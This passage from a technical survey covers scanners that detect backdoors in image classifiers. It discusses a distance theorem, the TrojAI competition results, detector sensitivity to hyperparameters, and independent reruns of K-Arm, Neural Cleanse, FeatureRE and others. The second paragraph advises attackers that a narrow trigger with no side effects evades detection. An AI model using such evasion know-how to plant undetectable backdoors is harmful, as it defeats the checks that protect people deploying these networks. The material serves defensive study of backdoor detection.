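If $\kappa\beta \ge 1$, the distance satisfies

$$\Big(\frac{\beta}{Z} - \frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\Big)P(B) \;\le\; d \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{Z}\,P(B), \qquad Z = 1 - P(A(B)) + \beta P(B).$$

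If the trigger is a sticker that never appears in ordinary photographs, $P(A(B))$ is practically zero and $\kappa$ is very large, so the two bounds coincide. When $\beta$ is 0.1 and the trigger works on every image, the distance is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. If the trigger works on only one of ten equally common classes, $P(B)$ is 0.1 and the distance falls to about 0.01. The smaller distance is consistent with source-specific backdoors being harder to find.

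In a real network, imperfect copies of the trigger often work too, which enlarges $B$ and increases the distance. Side effects on images without the trigger, such as the raised logits that K-Arm's pre-screening detects, also increase the distance. An attacker who wants to avoid detection should therefore use a trigger that tolerates little variation and doesn't affect other images. The theorem limits only the distance and doesn't predict the accuracy of any particular scanner.

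NIST's analysts instead trained decision trees on the competition results to predict from a network's properties whether the better scanners would judge it correctly. In round 11, these scanners correctly judged 76% of networks with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of those with more. Their accuracy also dropped by more than 20% on backdoored networks without a colour-filter trigger. This is surprising because a search for a small patch tends to miss filters. But many of these scanners may not have relied on inversion, as SRI's is the only inversion result that Reese and colleagues list for the round.

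Other patterns are less reliable. Less accurate networks were harder to judge in round 4, but more accurate ones were harder in round 11. The analysts also contradict themselves on how the share of triggered training images affected detection in round 4. They write that detection became harder as the share rose, but their summary of the round lists low shares among the difficult cases. The Indiana team's theorem supports the summary.

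Across all kinds of model, inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of the TrojAI rounds. Reese and colleagues warn that it assumes a consistent trigger that is small in feature space, and that it often needs careful tuning and a lot of computation.

### The scanner's own settings

Reese and colleagues also tested how much a detector's output depends on its settings. They used a detector based on boosted decision trees, which ranked third on its leaderboard with an ROC-AUC of 0.987. They varied one setting at a time, retrained the detector with 128 values of each, and ran every version on 119 models.

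When the learning rate was varied, 10% of the verdicts were wrong, compared with 6% for the number of trees and 1.4% for the minimum number of examples needed to split a branch. The learning rates that led to wrong verdicts overlapped heavily with those that led to right ones, so a user couldn't avoid the errors just by keeping the learning rate within a safe range. The top-ranked detector was also most sensitive to its learning rate.

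These tests used detectors from rounds on object detection and PDF malware, so the percentages don't apply directly to trigger inversion. But inversion scanners have a similar problem with thresholds. Yu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse's fixed threshold was no longer the best choice once the architecture or dataset changed.

### Reruns by other researchers

Outside TrojAI, most independent tests come from researchers who are introducing a new scanner and have little reason to make competing scanners perform as well as they can. The table compares the inventors' figures with some of these results and with results from TrojAI's hidden networks.

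| Scanner | Inventors' result | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | ROC-AUC of 0.89–0.91 on TrojAI training networks | 0.90–0.91 on hidden TrojAI networks |
| ABS | no overlap between scores of clean and backdoored networks within a dataset | ROC-AUC of 0.48–0.70 on hidden TrojAI networks |
| Neural Cleanse | all 6 backdoored networks detected, none of 5 clean ones flagged | 58% detected, 14% of clean ones flagged (Yu and colleagues) |
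| FeatureRE | 93% accuracy | 44% detected, 13% of clean ones flagged (Yu and colleagues) |
| BTI-DBF | right target label in at least 94% of runs | 5 of 20 networks with patch triggers flagged (BAN's inventors) |

The measures differ, so the size of each drop is only a rough guide. Of the five, only K-Arm kept its score, and its hidden networks closely resembled the ones it was developed on. In DISTIL's tests on round 11, K-Arm's accuracy fell to 62%. SRI scored 0.86 on that round's hidden networks, which suggests that the networks were harder but that inversion could still work on them.

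FeatureRE outperformed Neural Cleanse overall in the BAN paper's tests, but Yu and colleagues found the reverse. On CIFAR-10, where most of their triggers were not simple patches, FeatureRE detected only 27% of the backdoored networks, about half as many as Neural Cleanse, with a slightly lower false-alarm rate of 14%. The two methods performed almost equally on TinyImageNet, at 70% and 69%. On that dataset and GTSRB, Yu and colleagues saved time by searching only the suspected target label, so their results don't show how either method performs in a full scan of 200 labels.

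Yu and colleagues found that BARBIE, a 2025 scanner that examines the later layers of a network, detected 88% of the backdoored networks but also flagged 59% of the clean ones. If 1 network in 100 had a backdoor, only 1.5% of BARBIE's alarms would be right, so a detection rate means little by itself. Yu and colleagues had trained each clean network from scratch with a different random seed, and they suspect this made the networks too varied for BARBIE. Under the same 1-in-100 assumption, the error rates from the largest test of their own DFBScanner would make about 19% of its alarms right, but no outside team's results are available for comparison.

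There is much less evidence about vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them with the kind of architecture used in language models. Round 11 included them, and Reese and colleagues report accuracy for the three teams whose results varied most with architecture.

| Team | MobileNet | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| Indiana | 67% | 95% | 77% |
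| SRI | 84% | 83% | 76% |

All three did worse on vision transformers than on ResNet50, but two of them did even worse on MobileNet, a small convolutional network. SRI's figures are uncertain by five to seven percentage points, so its drop could be partly due to chance. Reese and colleagues also tried to run scanners from earlier rounds on these networks, but the scanners couldn't load the networks after an upgrade to the PyTorch software library.

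Yu and colleagues included a vision transformer among their TinyImageNet networks, but the only scanner for which they report a separate detection rate on it is DFBScanner, which found 97% of the backdoors. In *DF-LoGiT* (2026), which introduces an attack on vision transformers, Neural Cleanse found image-wide patterns that worked for every label it scanned, and a version of Neural Cleanse limited to small triggers flagged the wrong label.
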